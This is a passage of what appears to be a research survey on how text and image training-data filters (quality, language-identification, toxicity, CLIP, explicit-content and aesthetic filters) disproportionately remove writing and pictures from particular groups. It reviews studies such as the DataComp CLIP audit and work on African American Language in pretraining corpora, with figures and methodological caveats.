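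The remaining option is to supply context. When Dorn and colleagues told the language models that a group member had written the post, performance improved little. Adding four worked examples with explanations helped more. By the same calculation as before, GPT-3.5's false-positive rate fell from roughly 80% to 37%, and LLaMA 2's from about 70% to 21%. But both models also missed more harmful posts. The share GPT-3.5 detected fell from 97% to 90%, and LLaMA 2's share fell from 90% to 78%. A filter for web pages can use worked examples, but it seldom has information about who wrote a page.

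Chance and Chang gave the models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. This raised F1 for recognising reclaimed posts in four of the six systems whose instructions they could change, and lowered it in Llama 3 and WildChat. F1 rose most in ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, where a sentence stating that reclaimed language was allowed raised it from 0.45 to 0.64. The sentence also reduced the model's average probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so part of the gain came from flagging both kinds of post less readily. Even with the definitions, only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were more accurate than a rule that labels every post reclaimed. The systems tested date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger models may use the same definitions better.

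## Quality and language filters tested on writing from known groups

Quality filters and language identifiers react to the style and subject of a whole page, so short invented sentences are a poor test of them. Researchers have instead used real writing by people whose background they knew or could estimate from school addresses, website owners' descriptions of themselves, or a dialect detector.

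### School newspapers

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) used 910,000 articles that students at 1,410 American high schools published online between 2010 and 2019. They used each school's postcode to link its newspaper to census figures on house prices, education and rural population.

The team rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's published description. It is a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of words. The team trained it with equal parts Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to as examples of good text, and ordinary Common Crawl pages as examples of bad text. Its scores are probabilities, given here in points out of 100.

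Student articles scored lower than professional news. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, with other features held constant, articles about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Articles that used the first or second person scored five points lower, and scores rose by nine points with each doubling of length.

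Gururangan and colleagues then averaged the scores within each of 968 schools and estimated the effect of each social factor while holding the others constant.

| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Wholly rural county instead of wholly urban | −6.9 points |
| 50 percentage points more adults with a degree | +3.0 points |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 point |
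| Twice as many students | +0.6 points |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 points |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. By these estimates, a school in a wholly rural county where 15% of adults have a degree and a typical home costs $100,000 would score about 13 points lower than a school of the same size and type in a wholly urban county where 65% have a degree and a typical home costs $800,000. OpenAI gave pages with lower scores a smaller chance of entering the training data, but the study doesn't calculate how much smaller.

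The social factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools. The estimates also don't adjust for subject or length, although doubling an opinion piece's length changed its score more than any factor in the table. If rural newspapers print more short notices about school events, that could explain part of the gap. The filter would still favour urban newspapers, but that part of the gap would come from the subject and length of the articles rather than a bias against rural English.

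The study gives stronger evidence about class and place than about race. When the team added each school's racial make-up to the analysis, the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no detectable effect, while a larger share of Asian students was associated with higher scores. But the analysis held wealth and education constant, which hides any racial disadvantage that works through them, so a comparison without those controls might still show a gap.

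Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with other standards of good writing. Articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as unreliable scored about as well as articles from reliable ones. For 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an exam for people learning English, the correlation between the examiners' marks and the filter's scores was only 0.12. The filter's scores depended far more on the exam question, and essays answering a question about advertising scored over 50 points higher than essays on any other question. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer Prize-winning novels and non-fiction, and lower than amateur fan fiction.

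These tests show that the filter's scores are a poor guide to accuracy, skill and literary merit. OpenAI needed the filter to separate human writing from spam and broken pages, and the tests don't show how well it does that.

### Self-descriptions on ten million websites

A larger study, *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page in 24 Common Crawl snapshots. It used that page to learn about the site's owner and tested the filters on another page chosen at random from the same site. A language model identified the roles people gave themselves, such as "teacher" or "quilter", and other software identified places. The team left out race and gender because people state them less often on these pages and software would make mistakes.

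They ran ten filters and tried two extreme thresholds for most of them, since developers' choices vary. One threshold removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, and the other kept only the highest-scoring 10%. If a filter treated all groups alike, each group would lose 10% of its pages at the first threshold and keep 10% at the second. The table shows some of the occupations furthest from these rates, for four filters that differ only in their examples of good text.

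| Examples of good text | Removed most often | Kept most often |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages (as for GPT-3) | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% |
| Reddit-linked pages | Home inspectors 31%, realtors 26% | Game developers 43%, data scientists 35% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% |
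| Wikipedia | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% |

The filters mostly select pages by subject. Reddit users link to pages about games and software, so a filter trained on those links keeps game developers' pages. Wikipedia has many articles on classical music, so a filter trained on Wikipedia keeps sopranos' pages. A model probably loses little when a filter removes a home inspector's sales copy, but that is harder to say about pages by quilters or by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama". The Wikipedia filter removed about a fifth of the pages in the "momma" or "mama" group. All the filters that compare pages to a reference set gave lower scores on average to pages by people in less prestigious occupations, though the relationship was weak.

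Every filter favoured individuals over organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organisations can pay for editing. DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model, which check for things like length, repetition and odd symbols, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Organisations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive, and many are product lists. A country's economic output also had no significant relationship with how its pages scored. Both results went against what critics of these filters would predict.

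These results cover only people who have their own website with a page introducing themselves. The sample leaves out people who write only on forums and social media, where quality filters probably reject the most text. The study also tested each filter separately, so it doesn't measure the combined loss from applying several in a row.

### Language identification

Four of the ten filters in the *AboutMe* study were language identifiers. Every page in the sample was already likely to be in English, having scored above 0.5 on one widely used identifier. Even so, another identifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page connected with East Asia as one connected with Northern Europe. Subject explains some of this gap, because 29% of East Asian sites belonged to a group about products and equipment that scored badly everywhere. But with subject and length held constant, pages connected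 with Asia still scored lower than those from any other continent on all four identifiers.

To find out why, Lucy and colleagues looked at the individual paragraphs that the identifiers had classed as not English. Some were in English but full of names of products, people or places from elsewhere. Others were in another language, because the page mixed two languages or included a translation. Developers usually score each page as a whole, so a Chinese translation can cause the English text beside it to be removed. Scoring paragraphs separately would save some of this text. The study probably understates the problem, because it excluded pages that scored below 0.5 on the first identifier, and those pages would include the English that identifiers recognise least well.

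The difficulty is greater for creoles, many of which share much of their vocabulary with a larger language. About 15 million people speak French-based creoles, a group of 10 to 20 closely related languages. An ordinary language identifier picks the most likely language from a fixed list, so it can easily mislabel a creole page as French or as a related creole. *KréyoLID* (2025), by researchers at the French institute Inria and the Common Crawl Foundation, instead searches for one language at a time and, for some languages, cleans the results a second time. Filtering Common Crawl has so far produced only modest amounts of text, even for Hindi and Arabic in Latin letters, which millions of people write.

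Rarity makes these errors worse, as it does for toxicity classifiers. Suppose a crawl of one billion pages contains 10,000 in some creole. An identifier recognises 90% of them and wrongly labels one in 10,000 of the other pages as the creole. The resulting "creole" corpus has 9,000 real pages and about 100,000 false ones, so it is about 92% wrong. A stricter threshold removes false pages but also loses some real ones. Lucy and colleagues cite earlier audits that found such errors in multilingual corpora and traced them to similarities between languages and to identifiers trained on text unlike the web. A corpus can therefore list a language even when most of the text labelled as that language is something else.

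### African American Language in twelve corpora

Dialects of English raise the same recognition problem, and African American Language (AAL) is the best studied. Deas and colleagues ran the dialect detector from the C4 audit on 12 open pretraining corpora. The table gives the share of documents for which AAL was the detector's most probable label. C4 appears twice, with and without its blocklist, which had removed 42% of such documents in the C4 audit.

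| Corpus | Documents labelled AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| Dolmino | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2, the most lightly filtered corpus, has the highest share of documents labelled AAL, and FineWeb-Edu has the lowest. Deas and colleagues treat FineWeb-Edu as a baseline because it was never meant to contain everyday language. The lowest share they report among the other corpora is 0.007%. Based on the ratio of FineWeb-Edu's share to FineWeb's, the educational filter kept documents labelled AAL about a thirtieth as often as documents in general.

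All these figures depend on the detector, and its labels are often wrong. Three native speakers of AAL who had studied linguistics read 1,054 texts from the versions of C4 with and without the blocklist, and judged whether any part of each text showed features of the dialect.

| Detector's probability of AAL | Texts in which speakers found AAL features |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 36.3% |
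| 0.7 to 0.8 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 23.0% |

The detector was wrong most often when its confidence was highest. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which share vocabulary with the tweets it was trained on but are not in any dialect.

The speakers found AAL in about 42% of the texts when each row is weighted by its number of documents. If that rate held for every document the detector labelled AAL, AAL's share of C4 would be about 0.03% instead of 0.07%. But the rows cover at most about a fifth of those documents. In the rest, AAL was the most likely of the detector's four labels but had a probability under 0.5. The published check also doesn't cover AAL that the detector missed, so the true share could be lower or higher.

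The figures are better for comparing corpora with each other, since the same detector labelled them all. But some of the fall in measured AAL from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu comes from the stricter filter removing spam lists of rappers' names that the detector had mistaken for AAL.

### Lyrics, imitation and stereotypes

The speakers judged that 51% of the texts in filtered C4 that showed features of AAL were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to have a human author. The others included social media advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect, and posts by forum users exaggerating it. Since 42% of the labelled documents showed features of AAL, this suggests that only about one in five is AAL by a native speaker.

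Song lyrics are another source of the AAL in C4. About 12% of the documents labelled AAL shared a run of eight tokens with a large collection of hip-hop lyrics, rising to nearly 15% when the blocklist was not applied. Some ordinary phrases will match by chance because eight tokens is a short run, and the test misses lyrics with altered spelling. Hip-hop is an important part of Black culture, but a model trained on AAL mainly from lyrics will learn little about how people use it in conversation.

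The speakers also judged that 24.5% of the AAL texts in filtered C4 reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% would be inappropriate for a model to write. Both rates were higher among the texts that the blocklist had removed, which counts in the blocklist's favour.

The 24.5% is weak evidence, because the three speakers agreed on which texts were stereotyped only about as often as they would by chance. Their chance-corrected agreement was −0.02 for stereotyping and 0.19 for appropriateness, compared with 0.75 for whether a text had features of AAL. Deas and colleagues gave no detailed definitions because they wanted each speaker's own view. They also calculated agreement on only about 14 texts per pair of speakers, so the agreement figures are uncertain. The 24.5% is best understood as an average of three different opinions, and another three speakers could give a very different number.

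### Sixteen filters on two dialects

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on texts from RedPajama-v2. Half the texts were labelled AAL and half White Mainstream English, the variety associated with White Americans and typical of Wikipedia. Thirteen filters gave the AAL texts lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good writing, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains hardly any AAL.

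The result is less informative than the count of 13 suggests. The team used only texts to which the detector gave a probability of at least 0.8, and the speakers had found AAL in less than a third of the C4 texts in that range. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the texts labelled AAL were not in AAL, and the filters may have been giving lower scores to lists of keywords. The texts labelled AAL were also about a third shorter, and Lucy and colleagues found that most quality filters give longer pages higher scores. The test also compares average scores, not removal rates, which depend on the threshold as well.

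A second test used more reliable examples: transcripts of AAL speakers in conversation, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, because transcripts of natural speech are rare on the web. But the test has no matching transcripts of White speakers, so it can't show whether the filters penalise the dialect. Paired texts that say the same thing in both varieties, like those Mire and colleagues used to test reward models, would settle this.

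The evidence for queer slang is similar but thinner. *SLAyiNG* (2025) used the quality and toxicity filters from Dolma's pipeline to score example sentences for slang terms that had at least ten each. A small model trained on Dolma was worse at predicting the terms whose sentences had low quality scores, while toxicity scores made no significant difference. The paper suggests that quality filters, not toxicity classifiers, may be why such slang is scarce in the data. The correlation fits that explanation, but it would also appear if oddly spelled, informal sentences were harder for any model to predict.

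### Quality filters beyond English

Most quality filters were built for English, and developers are now extending them to other languages. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) made a Romanian counterpart to FineWeb-Edu, using the same scale and much the same method. They first graded 100 texts by hand to choose the language model that would do the rest of the grading.

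Models trained on the selected text did better on translated benchmarks, but the filter selected a different mix of subjects from the English one. Food and dining made up a similar share of the unfiltered text in both languages. After filtering, its share rose in Romanian and fell in English, and the Romanian corpus had much less science. Some of the difference may come from the team's use of a different classifier in each language to sort pages by subject. Still, it suggests that different models can select different writing even when they apply the same definition of quality.

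A quality classifier can also have high accuracy and still fail to recognise good writing. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes three classifiers for Arabic web text. On one set of pages, two of them had high accuracy but correctly identified none of the high-quality texts. This can happen when good pages are rare, because a classifier that rejects every page is then right about most of them.

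Many languages lack the material to train their own quality classifier. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) therefore used English classifiers to set the standard for other languages. They machine-translated about five million pages from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with two English quality classifiers, and trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. They then kept the highest-scoring 10% of pages in each language.

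This may impose an English idea of educational value on everyone else. The team tested for one form of that harm and found that their filter did not lower models' scores on benchmarks of regional and cultural knowledge. This is good evidence that the filter doesn't remove facts about other cultures, but the benchmarks don't test whether a model understands writing in a particular dialect. Applying the threshold separately in each language also protects languages better than dialects, because a Swahili page is compared only with other Swahili pages, while a blog post in AAL is compared with everything in English.

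### Is "quality" a measurement or a preference?

Gururangan and colleagues argue that every quality filter contains a language ideology, the sociolinguists' term for unspoken beliefs about which ways of using language are correct or valuable. Wikipedia, books and news come disproportionately from educated, urban and male writers, so a filter that favours text resembling these sources favours that kind of writer. Other standards have the same problem, since Pulitzer juries and language examiners also have preferences. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that no corpus is truly general-purpose, and that developers should state their criteria and explain why they suit the model. Ziems and colleagues likewise identify the definition of quality as one way developers' values enter a model.

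In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) start from the opposing hypothesis, that quality is a "measurable density of information and logical coherence rather than subjective ...". They reason that if this is right, a classifier trained in one language should recognise good text in another. They trained one on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and applied it to French pages. It ranked them in nearly the same order as a classifier trained on French, with a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be an identical order. A model trained on its selection scored slightly higher on French benchmarks than one trained on the French classifier's selection.

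This result would be hard to explain if the classifier had learned only the conventions of Nordic prose. But in every language, the examples of good text were exam questions, chatbot conversations and instructions with answers. The classifier could have learned to recognise that format, and Turki and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. Their examples of bad text were random web pages, which they assume to be mainly boilerplate, noise or informal prose. Treating informal prose as bad text is the kind of choice Gururangan and colleagues describe. The experiment shows that the classifier's preference carries over from one language to another, but it does not show that the preference is neutral.

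The main argument for quality filters is that models trained on filtered text usually score higher on benchmarks. How much this proves depends on the benchmarks. Turki and colleagues' examples of good text included questions from two multilingual exam collections, MMLU and INCLUDE, and their benchmarks included versions of both. A filter that selects text resembling exam questions should help a model pass exams. That is useful to anyone who wants a model to answer such questions, but the higher scores are weaker evidence that the text is better in general.

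Nait Saada and colleagues tested more directly whether the filters measure quality. They reason that if one text is cleaner than another, and not just different, training on the clean text should help a model even with messy text, because clean text is easier to learn from. They saw this effect in mixtures they built from clean and deliberately corrupted documents, but not in web pages ranked by a quality classifier. They conclude that the classifiers capture something closer to similarity of style and subject.

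In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference set into ten parts according to the filter's own scores. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth, the part most like the ordinary web. The researchers think this helps, because text that resembles the ordinary web is more likely to be noisy. But for groups who mostly write on the ordinary web, it means that even the examples of good text most like their own writing have little influence on what the filter keeps.

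The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which uses of a model should count, and less about what the filters do. Quality filters raise scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but they also favour certain subjects, formats and writers, and most of these tests would not show what a model loses as a result. Deas and colleagues point out that the benchmarks used to choose training data are unlikely to contain AAL, so a model could get much worse at understanding it without its scores falling.

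## Comparisons of image collections before and after filtering

The makers of several large open image collections use the CLIP filter, which removes images that the CLIP model rates as poor matches for their captions. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) measured which images this filter removes from CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from Common Crawl. CommonPool is the starting material for DataComp, a benchmark in which researchers filter the same pool, train the same kind of model on what they keep, and compare the models' scores.

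*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that CommonPool's makers had already run several filters for explicit images and text. The audit therefore measures only the later CLIP step, and any group that lost images to the earlier filters lost more than the audit's figures show.

### How the audit worked

Hong and colleagues used the small version of DataComp's pool, which has 12.8 million image-caption pairs. They scored every pair with CLIP and kept the top 30%, those with a similarity of at least 0.243, which left 3.84 million pairs. DataComp's creators had favoured this filter because it raised benchmark scores.

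The top-30% rule is still a common point of comparison. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) compared it with filters that an AI coding agent designed for the same pool. By then, only 8.77 million of the pool's 12.8 million images were still available online, so anyone repeating the audit would start with almost a third fewer images.

The pool has no labels for who is in the pictures, so Hong and colleagues inferred this from captions, faces and web addresses, then compared the pass rates of the resulting groups.

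### Captions that name a group

They first searched the captions for the identity words that Dodge and colleagues had used on C4. Captions with "homosexual", "lesbian", "transgender", "gay" or "bisexual" passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words. Captions with "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, about twice the overall rate. They excluded "black" and "white" because these words mostly described clothes.

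The low rates for LGBTQ+ words resemble those for C4's blocklist, although CLIP is not a toxicity filter and has no list of forbidden words. One likely reason is that the CLIP filter gives higher scores to captions that describe something visible. A model can usually detect whether a picture shows a woman, but most pictures of gay people contain nothing that indicates they are gay. A photograph of two men outside their new house may match "two men outside a house" better than "gay couple buys first home", though both captions are accurate.

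### Faces

Hong and colleagues estimated gender and age by running Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition, on 100,000 images. It found faces in about 18,000, and they used the 11,000 with exactly one face. Male faces outnumbered female faces by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards.

The pass rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for male faces than for female faces. Together these figures imply that about 29% of male faces and 25% of female faces passed, and that the female share fell from 41% to 38%, which is exclusion amplification. The loss from this step is modest, but it adds to any loss at the explicit-content filter.

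The pattern depends on age. Among people who appeared to be under 20, girls outnumbered boys and passed filtering more often. Among those who appeared to be over 20, men outnumbered women and passed more often, and older women had much lower pass rates than older men.

As a check, the team used CLIP's vectors to match each face to the most similar photographs from a set of 597 people who had stated their own gender and race. By this method, 24.9% of 2,444 female faces and 27.6% of 3,070 male faces passed the filter. The gap is in the same direction, but with samples of this size the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from half a percentage point to five percentage points.

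The results for race do not show the same amplification. Faces that this method labelled Asian passed the filter least often, followed by White, Latino and Black. White faces made up two thirds of the sample before filtering, so the largest group passed less often than two much smaller ones. The race labels are also less reliable than the gender labels. On held-out photographs from the reference set, they were right 90.6% of the time overall but only 65% for Latina women. The labels come from CLIP itself, so they reflect which faces CLIP treats as similar and may not match how the people in the pictures would describe themselves.

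Captions mentioning women passed often, while pictures of women passed less often than pictures of men. Both can be true because many pictures of women have captions that don't contain the word "woman". A stock photograph captioned "smiling woman with laptop" is likely to pass, whereas a family snapshot captioned "Margaret's birthday" is less likely to, because the caption gives CLIP much less to match with the image.

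### Languages and countries

Software identified 35.5% of a sample of 100,000 captions as English, and 48% of these passed the filter. If 30% of the whole sample passed, then about 20% of the other captions did, and filtering raised the English share from 35.5% to about 57%. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next-highest pass rates. In general, the rarer a language was in the pool, the less often its captions passed.

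CLIP was trained on English captions, so it is poorly equipped to measure whether a Thai caption fits its picture. A low score for a Thai caption reflects this lack of training and is little evidence of a mismatch, but the filter still removes the image and its caption.

Hong and colleagues also grouped all 12.8 million pairs by the country ending of the web address. The endings with the highest pass rates were mainly Western, and those with the lowest were mainly non-Western. When the team repeated the comparison with only English captions, the gap narrowed and some non-Western countries had high pass rates, though many still had low ones. Language therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

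Filtering did not favour advantaged groups in every case. Captions that mentioned better-paid or more prestigious occupations passed slightly less often than others, whereas Lucy and colleagues had found a weak tendency in the opposite direction for text filters.

### What the CLIP filter rewards

CLIP learned from 400 million examples which images and captions go together, so its score partly measures how well a pair fits the associations in those examples. Hong and colleagues cite earlier tests in which CLIP was more likely to label pictures of men "executive" or "doctor" than pictures of women. If a filter uses the same associations, a pair that confirms a stereotype should score higher than an equally accurate pair that doesn't.

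The team took captions that mentioned women or men, including by pronouns such as "her" and "his". For each common word in these captions, they compared how often captions containing it passed the filter when they also had a female term and when they had a male one. Captions with words such as "queen", "girl", "asian" and "valentines" passed much more often with female terms, and those with words such as "technology", "career", "tall" and "person" passed much more often with male terms.

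The examples fit the explanation but are weaker evidence than they look. The team reported the 20 words with the widest gap in each direction, including words that appeared in as few as 100 captions. If 50 of those captions mentioned women and 50 mentioned men, a gap of 20 points could easily arise by chance, and a search through many words will find some gaps that large. The captions also belonged to different pictures, so the images with "technology" and "his" may have had more accurate captions. A stronger test would keep the picture and change only the gendered word, or keep the caption and change the person shown.

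The main alternative explanation for nearly all the audit's results is how people write captions. The captions come from alt text, which many site owners write for search engines or leave out. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of a million popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text and 10.9% of the rest had uninformative alt text such as "blank".

Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 points above the next. Their customers find pictures by searching for words, so the sites have good reason to describe each picture literally. If a group appears mostly on personal blogs and seldom in stock photographs, the filter could remove most images of that group even if CLIP had no bias about the group itself.

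Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish the cause. The pass rates still show what the filter did to this collection, but the remedy depends on the cause. New captions could save pictures that failed because of careless alt text, but they would do less for pictures that CLIP scores poorly because of its own associations.

### Explicit material that stayed in

Hong and colleagues also checked what the filters had missed by looking up 100,000 of the pool's websites in a database from Cloudflare, an internet services company that sorts sites by content. These sites supplied about 400,000 pairs, of which 4,104 came from sites in categories such as pornography, violence and extremism. The CLIP filter kept 1,038 of those 4,104 pairs, or 25%, not much below the 30% it kept overall.

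The researchers then read the captions from these sites and found 211 that were sexually explicit. All 211 had passed DataComp's filters for explicit content, and 11 also passed the CLIP filter. One of the 11 described someone secretly filmed in the shower. The team chose not to look at the images, so it is unknown how many of them were explicit.

Eleven in 400,000 corresponds to about 350,000 pairs in the full pool of 12.8 billion. Hong and colleagues give a range of 250,000 to 450,000, but a count of only eleven is compatible with a total anywhere from about 180,000 to 630,000. Even that range is too narrow if several of the captions came from the same site.

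The CLIP filter removed 95% of the explicit captions, compared with 70% of all pairs. This counts in its favour, and may also help explain the low pass rates of LGBTQ+ words. In the C4 audit, most of the removed documents that mentioned lesbians or gay men were sexual or offensive. If the same is true of many captions with LGBTQ+ words, some of the removed captions belonged to pornography that a developer would want to remove. Hong and colleagues did not report how many of the removed captions were harmless, so that share is unknown.

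The two filters missed explicit captions and also removed material they should have kept. The CLIP step alone discarded 70% of the pool, and most of what it discarded must have been harmless.

### False alarms in detectors of explicit images

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three detectors of the kind that runs before the CLIP filter. They used pictures of people, all of which they considered safe, so every flag counted as a false alarm.

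The first detector is an image classifier trained on pictures scraped from the web. The second, supplied with LAION's LAION-5B collection, is a small network that scores an image from 0 to 1 using its CLIP vector. The third comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion and measures how close an image's CLIP vector is to those of 17 undisclosed concepts. The pictures tested came from Google's Conceptual Captions, a set drawn from the web, and from COCO, a widely used set of everyday scenes. The table shows the share that each detector flagged.

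| Detector | Women, Conceptual Captions | Men, Conceptual Captions | Women, COCO | Men, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| LAION's detector | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

LAION's detector wrongly flagged nearly one in five women in the Conceptual Captions pictures, about 28 times the rate for men. Most of these women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. As Birhane and colleagues note, Google removed pictures that its own pornography detectors flagged when it built Conceptual Captions, so probably few of the pictures flagged by LAION's detector were explicit.

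There were 7,069 pictures of men and 4,037 of women, or 75% more of men. If a developer removed every picture LAION's detector flagged, all of them harmless, the difference would grow to 114%. This is a larger change than the CLIP filter made in the DataComp audit.

Leu and colleagues also covered random regions of pictures and reran LAION's detector to see which parts affected the score. The face usually mattered most. In one picture, the detector relied on a woman's face although a man beside her was wearing much less. They noticed that many of the few men it flagged looked feminine or gender-nonconforming. They did not count these cases, but if the pattern is real, the detector would also remove harmless pictures of some transgender and gender-nonconforming people.

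All three detectors flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. In Conceptual Captions, LAION's detector flagged 8.4% of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of darker-skinned people. There were about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. The audit did not compare skin tones separately for women and men, so a different mix of genders could account for some of the gap. The same detector flagged 12.3% of people aged about 15 to 29, but none of the 223 pictures of people who looked 65 or older.

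*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) found a similar gap between the sexes in art. Two of three detectors wrongly flagged artistic nudes of women significantly more often than those of men.

Leu and colleagues did not measure how much pornography the detectors catch, partly because collecting such images raises ethical problems. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, researchers generated 36,000 explicit images, some in unusual settings, and found that detectors including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini misclassified between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual ones. The researchers designed these images to find the detectors' weak points, so error rates on ordinary web pornography are probably lower.

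Developers continue to use LAION's scores. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), on faster image generators, removed every training image with an explicit-content score of 0.2 or more, whereas Leu and colleagues had used a threshold of 0.7. If the scores come from the same detector, the lower threshold would flag all the women flagged in Leu and colleagues' test, and probably more. Ready-made software for preparing data also includes the detector, according to NVIDIA's *image.classifiers.nsfw*.

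### Filtering by beauty

Developers of image generators often add a filter for attractive pictures. The best known is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which uses an image's CLIP vector to estimate how people would rate it from 1 to 10. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) compared the captions of about 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5 with those of the 625,000 that scored at least 6.5.

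Captions that mentioned women were more likely than average to be in the higher-scoring set, while captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. Captions that mentioned Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were more likely to be in the set than those that mentioned Jews and Muslims. In the higher-scoring set, 15,706 captions contained "woman" or "women", 102 contained "gay", 20 contained "lesbian" and 9 contained "transgender". None contained "non-binary".

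Both the CLIP filter and the aesthetic filter therefore disfavour LGBTQ+ words. The aesthetic filter favours women, but it is less clear that they benefit. Taylor and colleagues link this preference to a tradition of Western art that presents women for male viewers, and they worry that more pictures of women in training data may help people generate sexual images of them. Nudity alone did not earn a high aesthetic score, however. Only 3 of 1,923 nude paintings in an online art collection scored 6.5 or higher, compared with about 3% of all works in the collection.

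The team also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5.

| Museum department | Images | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 49 |
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 35 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 1 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 0 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 |

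Taylor and colleagues see an imperial bias in these scores, because no African, Oceanian or Islamic work reached 6.5. But no Greek or Roman work did either, and European sculpture and decorative art scored almost as low. The high-scoring works were nearly all paintings, prints and photographs, including 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Much of the difference may therefore come from a preference for flat, realistic pictures over photographs of objects. Even then, filtering by these scores would remove most art from cultures whose surviving work is largely carved, woven or cast. Comparing only paintings from different cultures would help separate the two explanations.

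The narrow taste reflected in the predictor's scores is unsurprising given its training data. About 60% of the images came from an English-language photography contest site, whose members rated them. Another 34% were AI-generated, and 50 volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings for these. LAION's founder chose how to combine the sources by looking at the results and picking the ones he liked best.

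### How much each filter removes in a recent collection

In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe a new open collection of 104 million images for training image generators. They began with 2.9 billion image-caption pairs, nearly all from LAION and a similar collection called COYO. They left out LAION's non-English captions because they considered translations more reliable than captions taken from the web. This also excluded the images paired with those captions, and translating English captions cannot restore missing images from, for example, Thai or Swahili websites.

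Minimum standards for resolution and aesthetic score then cut the LAION and COYO images to about 91 million, or 3% of the original number. Later filters for explicit content removed about 2% of the merged pool. As with text, quality filters removed far more than filters for harm, so a small bias in the aesthetic score could affect more images than a large bias in the explicit-content detectors.

For explicit content, Aubin and colleagues ran three detectors and removed an image if any of them flagged it. This catches more pornography, but the combined false-alarm rate for any group is at least as high as the highest rate among the three detectors. They accepted this trade-off, and found that many images just over one detector's threshold were only mildly explicit or entirely safe, often showing nude sculptures and paintings.

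Stricter filtering does not always produce a better model. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) combined more than 200 datasets for training models that answer questions about images, and had AI models rate every question and answer for qualities such as relevance. Keeping a broad range of examples gave better results than filtering aggressively by these ratings. However, other researchers had already prepared these datasets, so they contained much less junk than a raw web crawl.

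## Training experiments with and without filtering

Researchers test whether a filter makes a model worse by training models that differ only in their data and comparing how much harmful output they produce and how well they handle text and pictures from particular groups. Most of these experiments use small models because training is expensive. The language models that researchers tested group by group had at most 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), far fewer than today's leading models.

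### Training on less toxic text

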